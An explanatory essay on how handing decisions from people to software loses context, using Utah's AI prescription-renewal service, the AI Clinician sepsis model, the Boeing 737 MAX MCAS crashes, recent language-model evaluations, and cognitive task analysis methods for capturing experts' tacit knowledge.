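# Handing decisions from people to automated systems and the loss of contextual understanding

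## What is handed over when a system makes a decision

Hospitals, carmakers, public agencies and employers increasingly let software make decisions that people used to make. The software works from inputs the organisation has recorded and a goal somebody has written down. The person who used to make the decision could usually also draw on earlier dealings with the case, a feel for which facts to trust, and some idea of what the decision was for. Much of that knowledge never reaches the software. Safety engineers count this transfer of decisions among the causes of a wider problem, the "semantic gap" between what people intend a system to do and what its written specification covers.

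### One prescription, renewed by a physician and by software

When a patient who takes a daily tablet for high blood pressure runs out of refills and asks for more, a physician ordinarily decides whether to renew the prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists much of the relevant information a physician can see with the full medical record open: trends in kidney function and blood pressure, a pregnancy or new diagnosis that the patient might not volunteer, a discharge summary showing that a hospital stopped the drug even though the prescription still looks active, and a colleague's worry that the patient skips doses. The physician may also learn something new while renewing the prescription. Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, told reporters that when patients come back after six months, their medical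 history or situation has often changed (Nonalgorithmic, *Who renews your prescription?*, 2026).

Since January 2026, Utah residents have also been able to use the company Doctronic, whose AI health assistant renews prescriptions for about 190 medicines at $4 each. State and federal law would not normally let an AI program do this, but Utah waived its requirements and the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

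*Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, describes a procedure for renewing prescriptions with software. The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software reads the drug and dose from the picture and checks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds dispensing records. It then asks her about eight topics, including what the drug is for, whether it works, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in her health. It applies clinical guidelines to her answers, then either sends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy or refers the case to a physician. It may not start a new drug or alter the treatment. A physician checks each renewal before it goes out for the first 250 patients, and afterwards for the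 next 1,000.

The Utah office calls the physician's full record "a clinical narrative" and the Surescripts data "a fill record". The AI also has the patient's answers, but nobody examines her. In a comparison published in Drug Topics (2026), a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient renewing lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, but the AI cannot.

The comparison so far has been too favorable to the physician. The office points out that a covering clinician often approves refills from a queue with little review of recent tests, and that most states let pharmacists dispense an emergency refill based on the dispensing history alone. Software that asks about eight topics may well gather more information than a hurried clinician does. But the office concedes that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness, which is what the Utah service handles. It responds that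 the service's list of medicines excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This answer is weaker than it seems, because the same memorandum proposes requiring blood results for several drugs still on the list, including the anticoagulant apixaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone.

### Decision function, context and specification

Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the agreement, commits the software to "the prescription renewal function currently performed by physicians". A *decision function* here is the work of interpreting a situation and choosing what to do, whether a person or a machine does it. *Context* means the facts, history, norms and purposes that bear on the right decision in a particular case. For the blood-pressure tablet, it includes last month's kidney test and the physician's reason for choosing this drug over another.

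A *specification* is the explicit statement of what a system should do. It can consist of rules, a training objective (the score a learning system adjusts itself to improve) or a written instruction. Doctronic's specification includes the list of medicines, the eight topics, the guidelines and the conditions for calling in a physician. The software cannot take into account any context relevant to a renewal that is missing from both the specification and the inputs.

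How much that matters depends on the task. A task's *complexity* is the number of facts, and interactions between them, that bear on the right decision. A task is *ambiguous* when the goal or the facts can defensibly be read in more than one way. Checking twelve drugs for interactions is complex but hardly ambiguous, because most of the answers are known from pharmacology. A two-month gap in a dispensing record is a single fact but an ambiguous one, because the patient may have forgotten her medication, been unable to pay for it, or stopped on a doctor's instructions.

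Goals can also be ambiguous, as the dispute over the purpose of refills in the Utah service shows. Doctronic's proposal treats refills as "repetitive administrative tasks" meant to keep the patient supplied. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that each refill "requires reassessment and clinical decision-making" and asked the state to suspend the programme. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Each side accurately describes some renewals. Automating a renewal that is only paperwork loses almost nothing, but if the renewal was also an informal check-up, the check-up disappears, quite possibly without anyone having decided to end it.

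### From advice to action

Most handovers are partial. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. At the lowest level of the choosing stage, a person decides without help from the computer. One level up, the software offers a full set of options. At higher levels it proposes a single option and, depending on the level, leaves the person to act on it, acts if the person approves, or acts unless the person objects in time. At the highest level it acts without consulting anyone.

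The Utah service is near the top of that scale. AI Clinician, a research system that advises on treating sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) in intensive care, is much lower at the last two stages. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) uses it as a case study.

| Stage | Utah renewals, after the first 250 patients | AI Clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Software reads the label, queries dispensing records and questions the patient | Software takes 48 variables, drawing on the electronic patient record |
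| Analysing it | Software screens for interactions, side effects and changes in health | Software assigns the patient to one of 750 states |
| Choosing | Software approves the renewal or refers it to a physician | Software recommends a dose range for fluids and for drugs that raise blood pressure; a clinician decides |
| Acting | Software sends the prescription to the pharmacy | A nurse gives the treatment |

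A system's formal authority can overstate or understate how much it decides in practice. Doctronic's AI had permission to act alone, but it completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests between January and September 2026, according to Doctronic's own figures, as reported by Nonalgorithmic. AI Clinician only gives advice, but Burton and colleagues warn that busy clinicians may stop questioning its recommendations, a tendency called automation bias. They also argue that a clinician must either form an independent opinion, which makes the system less useful, or accept the recommendation blindly, which means that it is no longer advice.

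The early stages of a decision deserve as much attention as the final choice. A person who makes the final choice but sees only what the software has gathered and summarised has handed over part of the decision, though an organisation chart will not show this.

### The semantic gap and its three causes

Burton and colleagues, a group of engineers, a physician, a lawyer and a philosopher, define the semantic gap as the difference between the functionality people intend and the functionality they specify. It opens when people's "implicit and ambiguous intentions" are more varied than any explicit statement of them. In the sepsis case, the intention is to treat and cure the patient, but the specification amounts to choosing actions that will probably move the patient towards higher-scoring states in a mathematical model that uses only the patient's present state, not their history.

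The group traces the gap to three causes. One is the complexity and unpredictability of the environment. A city street, for example, mixes vehicles and people of every size, speed and habit, the mix changes over the years, and no one can describe it completely. Another is the complexity and unpredictability of the system itself. An image classifier might put the probability of a pedestrian at 83% in one video frame and 26% in the next, although a human viewer could not tell the frames apart. "Complex" is used here as in *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022), for systems whose parts interact to produce behaviour that nobody could predict by considering the parts.

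The remaining cause is the increasing transfer of decisions from people to the system, including functions that "historically required human interpretation, ethical judgement and lawful behaviour". When a competent person supervises a machine, its specification can have gaps because the person fills them. For example, a driver who meets an obstacle in the lane may cross a solid white line to get round it. Traffic law forbids this but other drivers expect it, and a human driver resolves the conflict in a second or two without a rule for when to cross. A car with no backup driver needs that judgement in some explicit or learned form. Its designers must also decide what the car should do when no completely safe option exists.

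Pinto (2023), in *Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing such machines with older control systems. In a conventional system, people work out what they want and translate it into a limited set of commands, such as a temperature setting, which the controller follows. When the machine has to interpret the environment and the goals itself, designers can no longer put firm bounds on either.

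A machine learning system can learn from examples what nobody managed to write down, but Burton and colleagues argue that this only moves the difficulty. Designers who skip the full specification must later show that the learned behaviour matches the intent, and without a full statement of that intent they have little to check it against. Burton and colleagues found that in practice engineers narrowed the gap by limiting the task, for instance by confining automated driving to certain stretches of highway in limited weather. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, a review from January 2026, describes an industry that closes each gap it discovers by adding another function or operating mode, while rare situations keep turning up. It concludes that the semantic gap still has no general remedy.

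### The claim that the system lacks understanding

Claims about the third cause have become stronger over time. The 2019 claim was that transferring decisions makes the specification harder to write. Rueß and Burton went further, describing the transferred functions as ones that would otherwise need "non-specifiable properties such as human intuition or ethical judgement". Then Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, argued that the transfer causes trouble for a different reason, because the machine lacks the "semantic and contextual understanding" that a person brings to a decision.

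This last version is about the machine, while the earlier ones were about what people can write down. It could be false even where a complete specification is impossible, because a system might understand a situation that its designers never managed to describe. The sepsis case is an example where the claim holds. Patients lose fluid in ways that no instrument records electronically, and they also retain it. The software uses only the recorded numbers, so it may suggest more fluid for a patient when any clinician at the bedside could tell that the patient is already "waterlogged".

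Burton and McDermid state the claim in one clause of a list of causes, as a premise for their argument about regulation, and do not test it there. They consider machine learning only for specific tasks within a well-defined context, which they call "Narrow AI", and exclude artificial general intelligence and end-to-end machine learning, in which a learned model covers the whole path from input to action. AI Clinician falls within those limits, but a general-purpose language model that reads a physician's notes and asks follow-up questions does not. Settling whether the claim holds for current systems therefore requires testing it on them, not just citing the 2023 text.

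Semantic understanding concerns what facts mean, for example that a diuretic can upset the balance of salts in the blood. A model trained on a large share of the world's medical writing may have plenty of it. Contextual understanding concerns a particular patient's current situation, which general knowledge cannot supply. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) uses the term "runtime-value gap" for cases where a team knows that a factor matters but lacks its value in the live case. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* raised this problem about the software in Utah. They noted that public documents do not show that it can access laboratory results or physicians' notes, and added, in a line that Nonalgorithmic quotes: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." A more capable model would be more likely to ask the patient for the missing result, but the patient may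 not know it.

### Two ways to lose the understanding

The system never receives what the person knew, for reasons that go beyond missing data, and the people who remain lose knowledge too. Burton and colleagues describe their new job as a shift from active control to passive supervision, and Parasuraman and colleagues had already warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A supervisor who no longer makes the decisions gradually forgets what making them well involves. In Utah, the family physician whose patient renews by phone also misses the visit where, in Smith's experience, the changed circumstances come to light. When both losses occur together, there may be no one left with enough control and knowledge to deserve blame for a harmful decision, which is known as a responsibility gap.

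The losses also occur on different timescales. Whatever the system lacks is missing from its first day, so a careful organisation can look for the gaps before launch. The supervisor loses understanding over months or years, possibly faster when the system performs well, since there is less reason to intervene. Early checks will tend to miss this loss because the first reviewers still remember what they learned from doing the work themselves. Utah's schedule concentrates physician review on the first 1,250 patients. After that, a clinician sees a case mainly when the software's own rules, the patient or a pharmacist sends it back.

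## Why human understanding does not pass to the system

Context fails to reach automated systems for several unrelated reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. A hospital can buy a sensor to measure something that nobody was measuring, but the sensor will not help if an experienced nurse cannot say what worries her about a patient. Many of the best examples come from intensive care, because researchers have studied the AI Clinician, an advisory system for sepsis, closely enough to show where context is lost.

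### Facts that nobody records

A patient's fluid balance is the fluid that has gone in minus the fluid that has come out. The figure is often inaccurate, according to *Fluid balance versus weighing*, though it looks like a measurement on a screen. The electronic record does the sum, but nurses enter urine, drainage, vomit and other outputs by hand, and the list can run to 26 items. Nobody measures the water that evaporates from the body. *Association of endothelial and glycocalyx injury biomarkers with fluid administration* followed clinical practice and generally assumed a loss of 1,000 millilitres a day for a patient with a normal temperature, plus an allowance for fever.

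A clinician can partly make up for an unreliable number by looking at the patient. If nobody enters what she sees, it is *unrecorded information*, meaning information that the human decision-maker can use but that is missing from the system's inputs.

Such gaps also distort what a system learns from past decisions. Doctors treat sicker patients more aggressively, and those patients also die more often. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) warn in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that without data on how sick each patient was, software may learn that the treatment did the harm. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) recounts a related experiment by Michael Oberst and David Sontag. They took data from a sepsis simulator, hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status, and had software learn a treatment policy (a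 rule for choosing treatments) from the rest. Standard methods for judging a policy from past records rated it too highly. When Oberst and Sontag ran the policy in the simulator, where the hidden facts still affected the patients, it did badly.

Critics of the AI Clinician published the chart of one patient whose blood pressure stayed at about 50 mmHg, well below the usual target of 65, for more than ten hours while the doctors hardly raised the dose of medication. In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), the system's developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, called this "a very unusual decision" at face value and thought that external factors most probably explained it. They may well be right, but if so, the doctors' reason was not in the data, and software learning from such a chart would have only the low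 pressure and the low dose.

### Skill that its holder cannot put into words

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. Most of us can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but could not describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. If an expert's skill is like this, the specification she writes before the handover will be incomplete, however willing she is. It may also be misleading, because, as Burton and colleagues point out, when clinicians explain how they decide, some of the explanation may be a rationalisation made up afterwards.

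Face recognition also shows a limit of Polanyi's argument. Software can now recognise faces because it learned from photographs, even though nobody wrote down the rules. A system can learn an unspoken skill this way when the data contain both what the expert perceived and good examples of what she did.

The data used to train an automated system often lack both the information people use to make decisions and consistent examples of those decisions. A table of vital signs leaves out the patient's colour, breathing and manner, whereas a photograph contains nearly everything a person uses to recognise a face. The examples of human decisions may also be inconsistent. In the simulations reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians who had the same information about a patient prescribed widely different doses of fluid and of vasopressors, the drugs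 that raise blood pressure. Some of that variation may reflect skill and some habit, and the doses alone do not show which.

Office work leaves more traces. *Hivemind* (2026) proposes a network of AI assistants that record what comes up while people work with them, such as the reasons for a choice or the lessons of a failure, and share it with colleagues' assistants. The assistants would capture only "tacit-knowledge residues", the part that people happen to express, and not everything that Polanyi had in mind. Software developers already face this limit. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people who build AI agents for programming and surveyed another 80. Although these agents can search a whole codebase, inaccessible tacit knowledge was still among the six main challenges that emerged. According to *Correctness, confidence, and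 context* (2026), some implicit knowledge is out of reach only because recognising it takes too long a chain of reasoning, and a more capable model should help in those cases.

### Purposes and norms that complete an instruction

Suppose an employer pays a worker for each box he carries across a room, and someone leaves a vase in his path. The worker walks around it. His contract doesn't mention vases, but he knows what the employer would want and what the law and ordinary decency require. A robot rewarded only for each box it carries has no reason to take the longer route around the vase.

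Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), use the economics of contracts to explain the difference. Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not specify what the parties should do in every circumstance, and almost all contracts are incomplete. They work anyway because law, custom and shared culture supply the missing terms. A written goal for a machine is incomplete in the same way, but the machine may have no access to the institutions that supply the missing terms in human contracts. On this account, writing a longer specification helps less than one might hope, because people rely on those institutions as well as on the written contract.

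*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) observes that we expect human decision-makers to act "reasonably", but that what is obviously reasonable to people is very hard to turn into requirements.

A small experiment by Gottesman and colleagues shows how an incomplete instruction can go wrong in medicine. They trained software to decide only when to put a patient on a ventilator, and it recommended this noticeably more often than clinicians did. It had learned to identify patients who needed more care, and ventilation was the only care it could give. A doctor would know without being told that ventilation is a poor substitute for fluids or vasopressors. When the researchers added those treatments to the software's options, the excess disappeared.

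Purposes are also lost because organisations do not write them down. Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?*, argue that an AI system often cannot trace why someone made a decision from company documents, which are written for human readers. They contrast finding the cheapest supplier, which is a measurable goal, with improving workers' health, where someone must first decide what counts as an improvement. Their position paper draws on two manufacturing cases, so it illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is.

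### How the AI Clinician loses a patient's history

The AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns which sequences of actions earn the highest total reward. It learned from old records, not by experimenting on patients. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the training data included 17,083 patients from Boston intensive care units, from a database covering 2001 to 2012.

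The developers cut each patient's stay into four-hour blocks. For each block, the software assigns the patient to one of 750 states, which are clusters of patients with similar values for the 48 variables. It then chooses one of 25 treatments, each combining one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. It estimates from the records how often patients in a given state who received a given treatment moved to each of the other states. It counts survival at 90 days as a reward and death as a penalty, and recommends the treatment with the highest expected total reward.

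The underlying model is a Markov decision process, which treats the present state as a sufficient summary of everything that came before. If *s* is the present state, *a* the treatment and *s′* the next state, the probability of *s′* is P(*s′* | *s*, *a*), which depends only on *s* and *a*. A doctor's decision, however, depends on the patient's whole history, including how the patient arrived at *s*.

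Each step loses information. The software merges events within each four-hour block into one summary, and Komorowski and colleagues concede that four hours is "quite coarse", a compromise with the available data. The clustering discards far more. Even if each of the 48 variables could only be high or low, there would be about 281 trillion combinations, and the software sorts them into 750 groups. It then ignores how the patient reached the current state. A patient whose blood pressure has risen to 60 and one whose pressure has fallen to 60 may get the same advice, unless one of the 48 variables reflects the trend.

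In *Artificial intelligence in health care*, Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) note that one possible result is sudden changes in vasopressor dose that go against usual practice. Clinicians tend to leave a treatment alone. This inertia can be a fault, but it is not clear that it always does harm.

To measure how much the choice of states can matter, Gottesman and colleagues built a similar sepsis model with 100 clusters, then repeated the clustering four times, changing only the random starting point. The new versions agreed with the original about treatment only 26% of the time. When they used 200 clusters, agreement with the original fell to 14%. Their model was cruder than the AI Clinician, so these figures do not carry over directly, but they show that an algorithm's advice can depend heavily on arbitrary differences in how it groups patients.

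#### The waterlogged patient

Burton and colleagues warn that unrecorded fluid losses could lead the AI Clinician to suggest more fluid for a patient who already has too much, but they do not explain how. The warning seems counterintuitive at first, since an unrecorded loss should leave the patient with less fluid than the chart implies. Comparing two patients with the same recorded values, including low blood pressure, makes the danger clearer.

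One woman has had a fever for two days and has lost a lot of water through her skin and breath, so she needs fluid. The other has lost little, but fluid has leaked from her blood vessels into the surrounding tissue, as often happens in critical illness. Her blood pressure is low even though her body holds too much water. The software puts both women in the same state. If most earlier patients in that state were like the feverish woman, those who received fluid tended to survive, so the software recommends fluid for everyone in the state. A clinician who sees the second woman's swollen legs and hears the fluid in her lungs would hold off on giving her fluid.

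This argument is about harm that could happen, not a reported injury, and the best available test is evidence against it. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four hazardous decisions and counted how often doctors had made them and how often the AI Clinician would have. One was giving the maximum dose of fluid to a patient with normal blood pressure and clear signs of overload. The doctors had done this at 3,517 of 9,409 such decision points, or 37%. The software chose the hazardous option less often than the doctors in this scenario and two others, and in the fourth the difference was not statistically significant. It also generally recommends less fluid than patients received.

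But Festor and colleagues had to define overload from the record, as a running balance of more than ten litres and high pressure in the central veins, which they call a poor proxy for fluid volume. Their test therefore leaves out patients like the woman with the swollen legs, whose overload does not appear in the recorded data. They also acknowledge that context missing from the data may explain some of the doctors' apparently dangerous choices. The software may avoid a common human error in most patients and still be wrong about a few whom any clinician at the bedside would treat correctly.

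#### Putting the history back

Designers can restore much of the lost history. In *An Empirical Study of Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Killian, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built the patient's state from the sequence of observations and found that this helped software learn effective treatment policies. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested a newer sepsis system that takes in other illnesses, medications and earlier treatment decisions. Across 6,928 patients, the estimated results of following its advice were better than those of the doctors' own decisions.

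The system's advantage over the doctors shrank sharply in complicated cases, where the estimates leaned towards the doctors, though not by a statistically significant margin. These cases included patients with abnormal readings in several organ systems and patients for whom the reasonable treatments differed widely. The same did not happen among patients who were simply very ill, so complexity seems to have caused the drop. More patient history therefore did not supply everything a difficult case requires.

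Even the favourable comparisons rely on past records, so they share the weakness that the simulator experiment exposed. In *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026) point out that these methods assume the record contains everything that influenced both treatment and outcome, which is "rarely true". As of May 2026, they knew of no prospective randomised trial of an "AI clinician".

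### Right in the model, wrong in the world

In 1950 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about literal-minded machines, an idea David Woods and Erik Hollnagel took up in *Joint Cognitive Systems* (2006). A literal-minded machine cannot tell whether its model of the world matches the real world, so it may take the right action for the situation in its model and cause a disaster in the actual situation.

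Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after their software acted on false sensor readings. Boeing had added the software, called MCAS, to push the nose down if the aircraft pitched up too far. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights, the sensor's readings indicated that the nose was dangerously high. Pushing it down would have been correct if the readings had been true, but the aircraft was flying at a normal angle, and MCAS drove it towards the ground. After each push MCAS stopped, then started again five seconds later, for as long as the false reading lasted.

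The pilots of the first aircraft, Lion Air Flight 610, had never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals and training. By the time Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed, pilots had a procedure for switching off the electric trim, which MCAS used to move the tail, and turning a wheel by hand instead. At the speed of the dive, the force of the air on the tail was too great for the wheel to work. The only option left was to switch the electric trim back on, which reactivated MCAS.

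This was, in part, ordinary bad engineering, since the aircraft carried a second sensor of the same kind and comparing the two would have exposed the fault. This matters in practice because a second source of evidence is often cheap. But someone has to realise that a check is needed, and Boeing had not treated MCAS as critical to safety. Leahy and colleagues say that engineers still need methods for detecting that a system's model no longer fits what it represents. Existing monitors can show, for instance, that a car is braking less well than it should, but they are not designed to show that its whole model of its surroundings is wrong.

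Medical software has a milder version of the same problem. Habli and colleagues give the example of a clinician who may ignore a wildly abnormal blood result because she suspects a sampling mix-up or a typing error. She treats the number as evidence about the patient, which can be mistaken, whereas a system like the AI Clinician treats it as part of the patient's state.

### What language models do with context

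Much of this describes machines that work from a fixed list of numbers. A large language model can read the discharge letter, the hospital's policy and last month's correspondence. It has also been trained on an enormous amount of writing about how people behave and what they value, so it would hardly need to be told about the vase. The claim that machines lack semantic understanding is now hard to defend as a general claim about current AI. Contextual understanding is harder to judge, because a model can get a particular case wrong either because it lacks context or because it misuses the context it has.

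Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, come closest to isolating misuse. They gave a language model the coded health records of 277 patients in north-west England and asked it to find problems with their medicines and propose what to do. An experienced clinician then judged its answers using the same records. Neither had any free-text notes, so the clinician had no information about these patients that the model lacked.

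The model flagged every patient who had a problem and correctly cleared 83% of those who had none. But it correctly identified all the problems and the remedy in only 47% of patients. Failures of contextual reasoning outnumbered factual errors by six to one. The model gave overconfident answers when the facts were uncertain, applied standard guidelines without adjusting them to the patient, and made wrong assumptions about how care works in practice. The evidence is limited because the study relied on one clinician's judgement and its main model, gpt-oss-120b, dates from August 2025. However, the same patterns appeared in the other models the team tried.

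Other tests suggest that the weakness extends beyond medicines. Each of the 1,899 tasks in *CL-bench* (2026) requires knowledge that a model is unlikely to have learned in training, and comes with material containing that knowledge. GPT-5.1, the best model at the time, solved 23.7% of them, though later models have probably done better. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) reports that clinical models lose accuracy when patients describe the same medical facts in their own words. This matters because much of the context in a consultation comes from the patient's own account.

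A model may also fail to request context that is available to it. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models 20 difficult blood cancer cases. Each case had three rounds, from the first appointment to the choice of long-term treatment, and the models had to request test results one at a time. They obtained 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, often without requesting the genetic results that should guide treatment. Models that gathered more information also tended to score higher. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68%. The researchers did not test doctors on the same cases, so the scores do not show whether a specialist would have done better. Newer models generally outperformed older ones, which suggests that this failure will diminish.

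In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) studied how models respond when context is missing. He deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and gave the rest to four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. A good reply would acknowledge the gap, ask about it or at least avoid a confident conclusion. Two independent clinicians judged a sample of 50 replies without knowing which model had written them. The stricter one found 52% appropriate, the other 70%. AI judges passed between 66% and 84%, so an organisation that relies on automated grading may overestimate how well a model handles missing information.

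The deletions were crude. Of the 33 different shortened messages in the sample, 14 could still be answered, and some only asked for help with rewriting. But the clinicians were slightly harsher, at 46% and 68%, on the 28 replies where Afrasyab judged that relevant clinical information had been lost. A better model could not have recovered the deleted sentences through reasoning, and could at most have noticed that they were missing.

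### What better models repair

Better models help most with recovering lost history. A system that can read the entire record does not have to reduce a patient to one of 750 states, though Braitsch and colleagues suspect that models still overlook details in long material.

Better models also make up for many missing purposes and norms, provided people have written about them. The training data includes widely shared expectations, but probably not the way one particular clinic handles repeat prescriptions. Some of the errors that Normand and colleagues found look like the result of missing local knowledge of this kind. An organisation can reduce these errors by writing its practices down, which would have been of little use with older software that could not read them.

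Models can learn some tacit skill from examples and from the fragments people mention at work, but a skill that depends on touching or watching a patient stays with the person unless someone records what she perceives. More intelligent models also only partly overcome literal-mindedness. A model that has both a strange blood result and a nurse's note contradicting it may work out that the result is wrong. With only the result, it can at best flag an extreme value, and it will miss a false reading that looks plausible. Similarly, a more intelligent MCAS connected to the same single sensor would have had little more information to use.

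No model can use an unrecorded fact until someone supplies it. If a nurse has written in the notes that the woman's legs are swollen, a language model reading them could advise against more fluid, which the AI Clinician could not do. But if the nurse noticed the swelling and didn't write it down, both systems are working from the same numbers.

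## Find out what the people now deciding know

A nurse who notices that a patient's legs are swollen will act on it whether or not she writes it down. Before an organisation automates her decisions, it should find out what she relies on to make them. Psychologists have developed interviews and observation methods, called cognitive task analysis, to learn what experienced people notice, expect and decide as they work. A statistical test can also check, from past records alone, whether experts know something useful that the records lack.

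Simply asking people to explain their job misses much of what they know. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* (Zehnder, Law and Schmölzer, 2019) reports that medical experts who teach a procedure typically leave out about 70% of the critical decisions it requires, probably because experience has made those decisions largely unconscious. The review also describes interviews with expert nurses about how they recognise early sepsis in newborn babies. Of the signs the nurses used, 36%, including poor muscle tone and "sick eyes", appeared in neither the medical literature nor the training materials. A team that wrote its specification from those sources alone would have missed these signs.

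### Watch the work and compare it with the written procedure

Reading the written procedures first takes little effort and saves the experts from having to explain basic terms, but the procedures often describe the work badly. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) describes a weather forecaster at an airfield who predicted when fog would lift by looking towards the city and counting the visible floors of a tall building. If she couldn't see the tenth floor by 10 a.m., pilots would not take off until after lunch. Her rule was valuable, but an official procedure would be unlikely to include it.

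Watching people work reveals habits like this. In the same project, the researchers photographed the forecasters' office and found one workstation covered in sticky notes, which confirmed what the forecasters had told them about its troublesome software. Some forecasters also kept their own paper files of difficult cases, which a designer who looked only at the official databases would have missed.

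Someone also has to ask people about their decisions, because observation has limits. Brown, Power and Gore (2024) point out in *Cognitive Task Analysis* that an observer can see when a person makes a decision and what steps follow, but can't easily see how or why they made it.

Hoffman suggests going through the written procedures one at a time with an experienced worker, asking what each procedure is for, how often the worker looks at the document, and whether they really do it that way or take shortcuts. In the weather project this took about five minutes per procedure, though it usually needs a second round and more than one worker.

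Why workers depart from a procedure matters as much as the fact that they do. They may skip a step because it is out of date, because they are short of time, or because the rule ignores something important. A designer can drop an outdated step, but should check that a habit that only saves time is safe before building it into the software. If the rule ignores something important, the specification needs to include it. For example, a driver may cross a solid white line to get round an obstacle that the rule doesn't account for.

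All this depends on workers speaking candidly. Those who expect to be punished for breaking rules will describe the official procedure, and those who expect the software to replace them have little reason to help improve it. Before the interviews begin, managers should settle whether either will happen.

### Interview people about hard cases

Experts find it easier to recall a particular case than to state their general rules. The critical decision method, a form of cognitive task analysis, uses this. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (1988) describes how Klein, MacGregor and their colleagues developed the method with commanders of firefighting crews.

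The interviewer first helps the expert choose an incident, usually from the last three months, in which a less experienced person might have failed. The expert tells the story with few interruptions. Together they build a timeline of what happened and what the expert knew at each point. The interviewer then goes back over the timeline and asks what changed the expert's understanding and where somebody else might have acted differently.

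Different questions bring out different knowledge. When asked about cues, firefighters mentioned the colour of the smoke, which indicates how hot a fire is. A question about similar past incidents revealed that one commander had ordered a crowd to move back because he remembered a billboard that had crashed into the street when its supports burned away. Interviewers also ask what information experts wanted but lacked, and what would have happened if they had not acted.

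The method rests on a theory of how experts decide under pressure. Klein and MacGregor argue that experienced commanders rarely compare a list of options. They recognise a familiar type of situation, think of a typical response, and consider another only if the first won't work. If so, asking an expert which factors she weighs encourages her to rationalise. Asking about a real case reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because people also reconstruct their memories. Klein and MacGregor acknowledge that their analysis of decision points relied largely on inference.

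For prescription renewals, an interviewer might ask a physician about the last time she refused a refill that looked routine. The interviewer could then ask what made her hesitate, whether a new colleague would have noticed it, and whether she would have refused if the hospital's letter had arrived a week later. Hoffman adds a useful question about times when the expert's judgement conflicted with the data or equipment. The answers give the organisation a list of situations in which software using the same data might go wrong.

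Asking only about hard cases can bring out people's rare skills but may miss what they do during ordinary work, such as informally checking on a patient during a routine prescription refill. It helps to ask about a few ordinary cases as well.

Interviewers should record how signs combine as well as which signs matter. Miletello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills*, studied how nurses in neonatal intensive care recognise necrotising enterocolitis, a serious bowel disease. Any baby in intensive care is likely to show each of its early signs at some point. Expert nurses recognise the disease by following small changes over time and noticing when they cluster. A checklist of separate signs would lose these patterns, much as the AI Clinician loses a patient's history.

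#### Choosing whom to ask, and how much to spend

Klein and MacGregor warn that rank and years of service don't always match performance, and that the best people may be too busy for interviews or dislike them. Hoffman distinguishes experts from competent workers who follow the same steps each time. A team that interviews only those workers will mostly hear the written procedure again. Zehnder and colleagues add that doctors, nurses and midwives may describe the same task very differently, and that knowledge from a large specialist hospital may not apply in a poorly equipped clinic.

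A full study takes many people and a lot of time. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* (2026), which gives guidance for assessing surgeons, typically calls for more than 15 experts and about three to six months. In *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, Militello (2026) describes three less demanding techniques for people with no training in psychology: a diagram of the task, a set of questions that collect examples of expertise, and an interview that explores one incident in depth.

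Brown and colleagues recommend cognitive task analysis for complex, uncertain work and for thinking that people find hard to put into words. A clinic could therefore skip the analysis for checking drug interactions and spend its time on unexplained gaps in patients' dispensing records.

### Sort the findings by kind of knowledge

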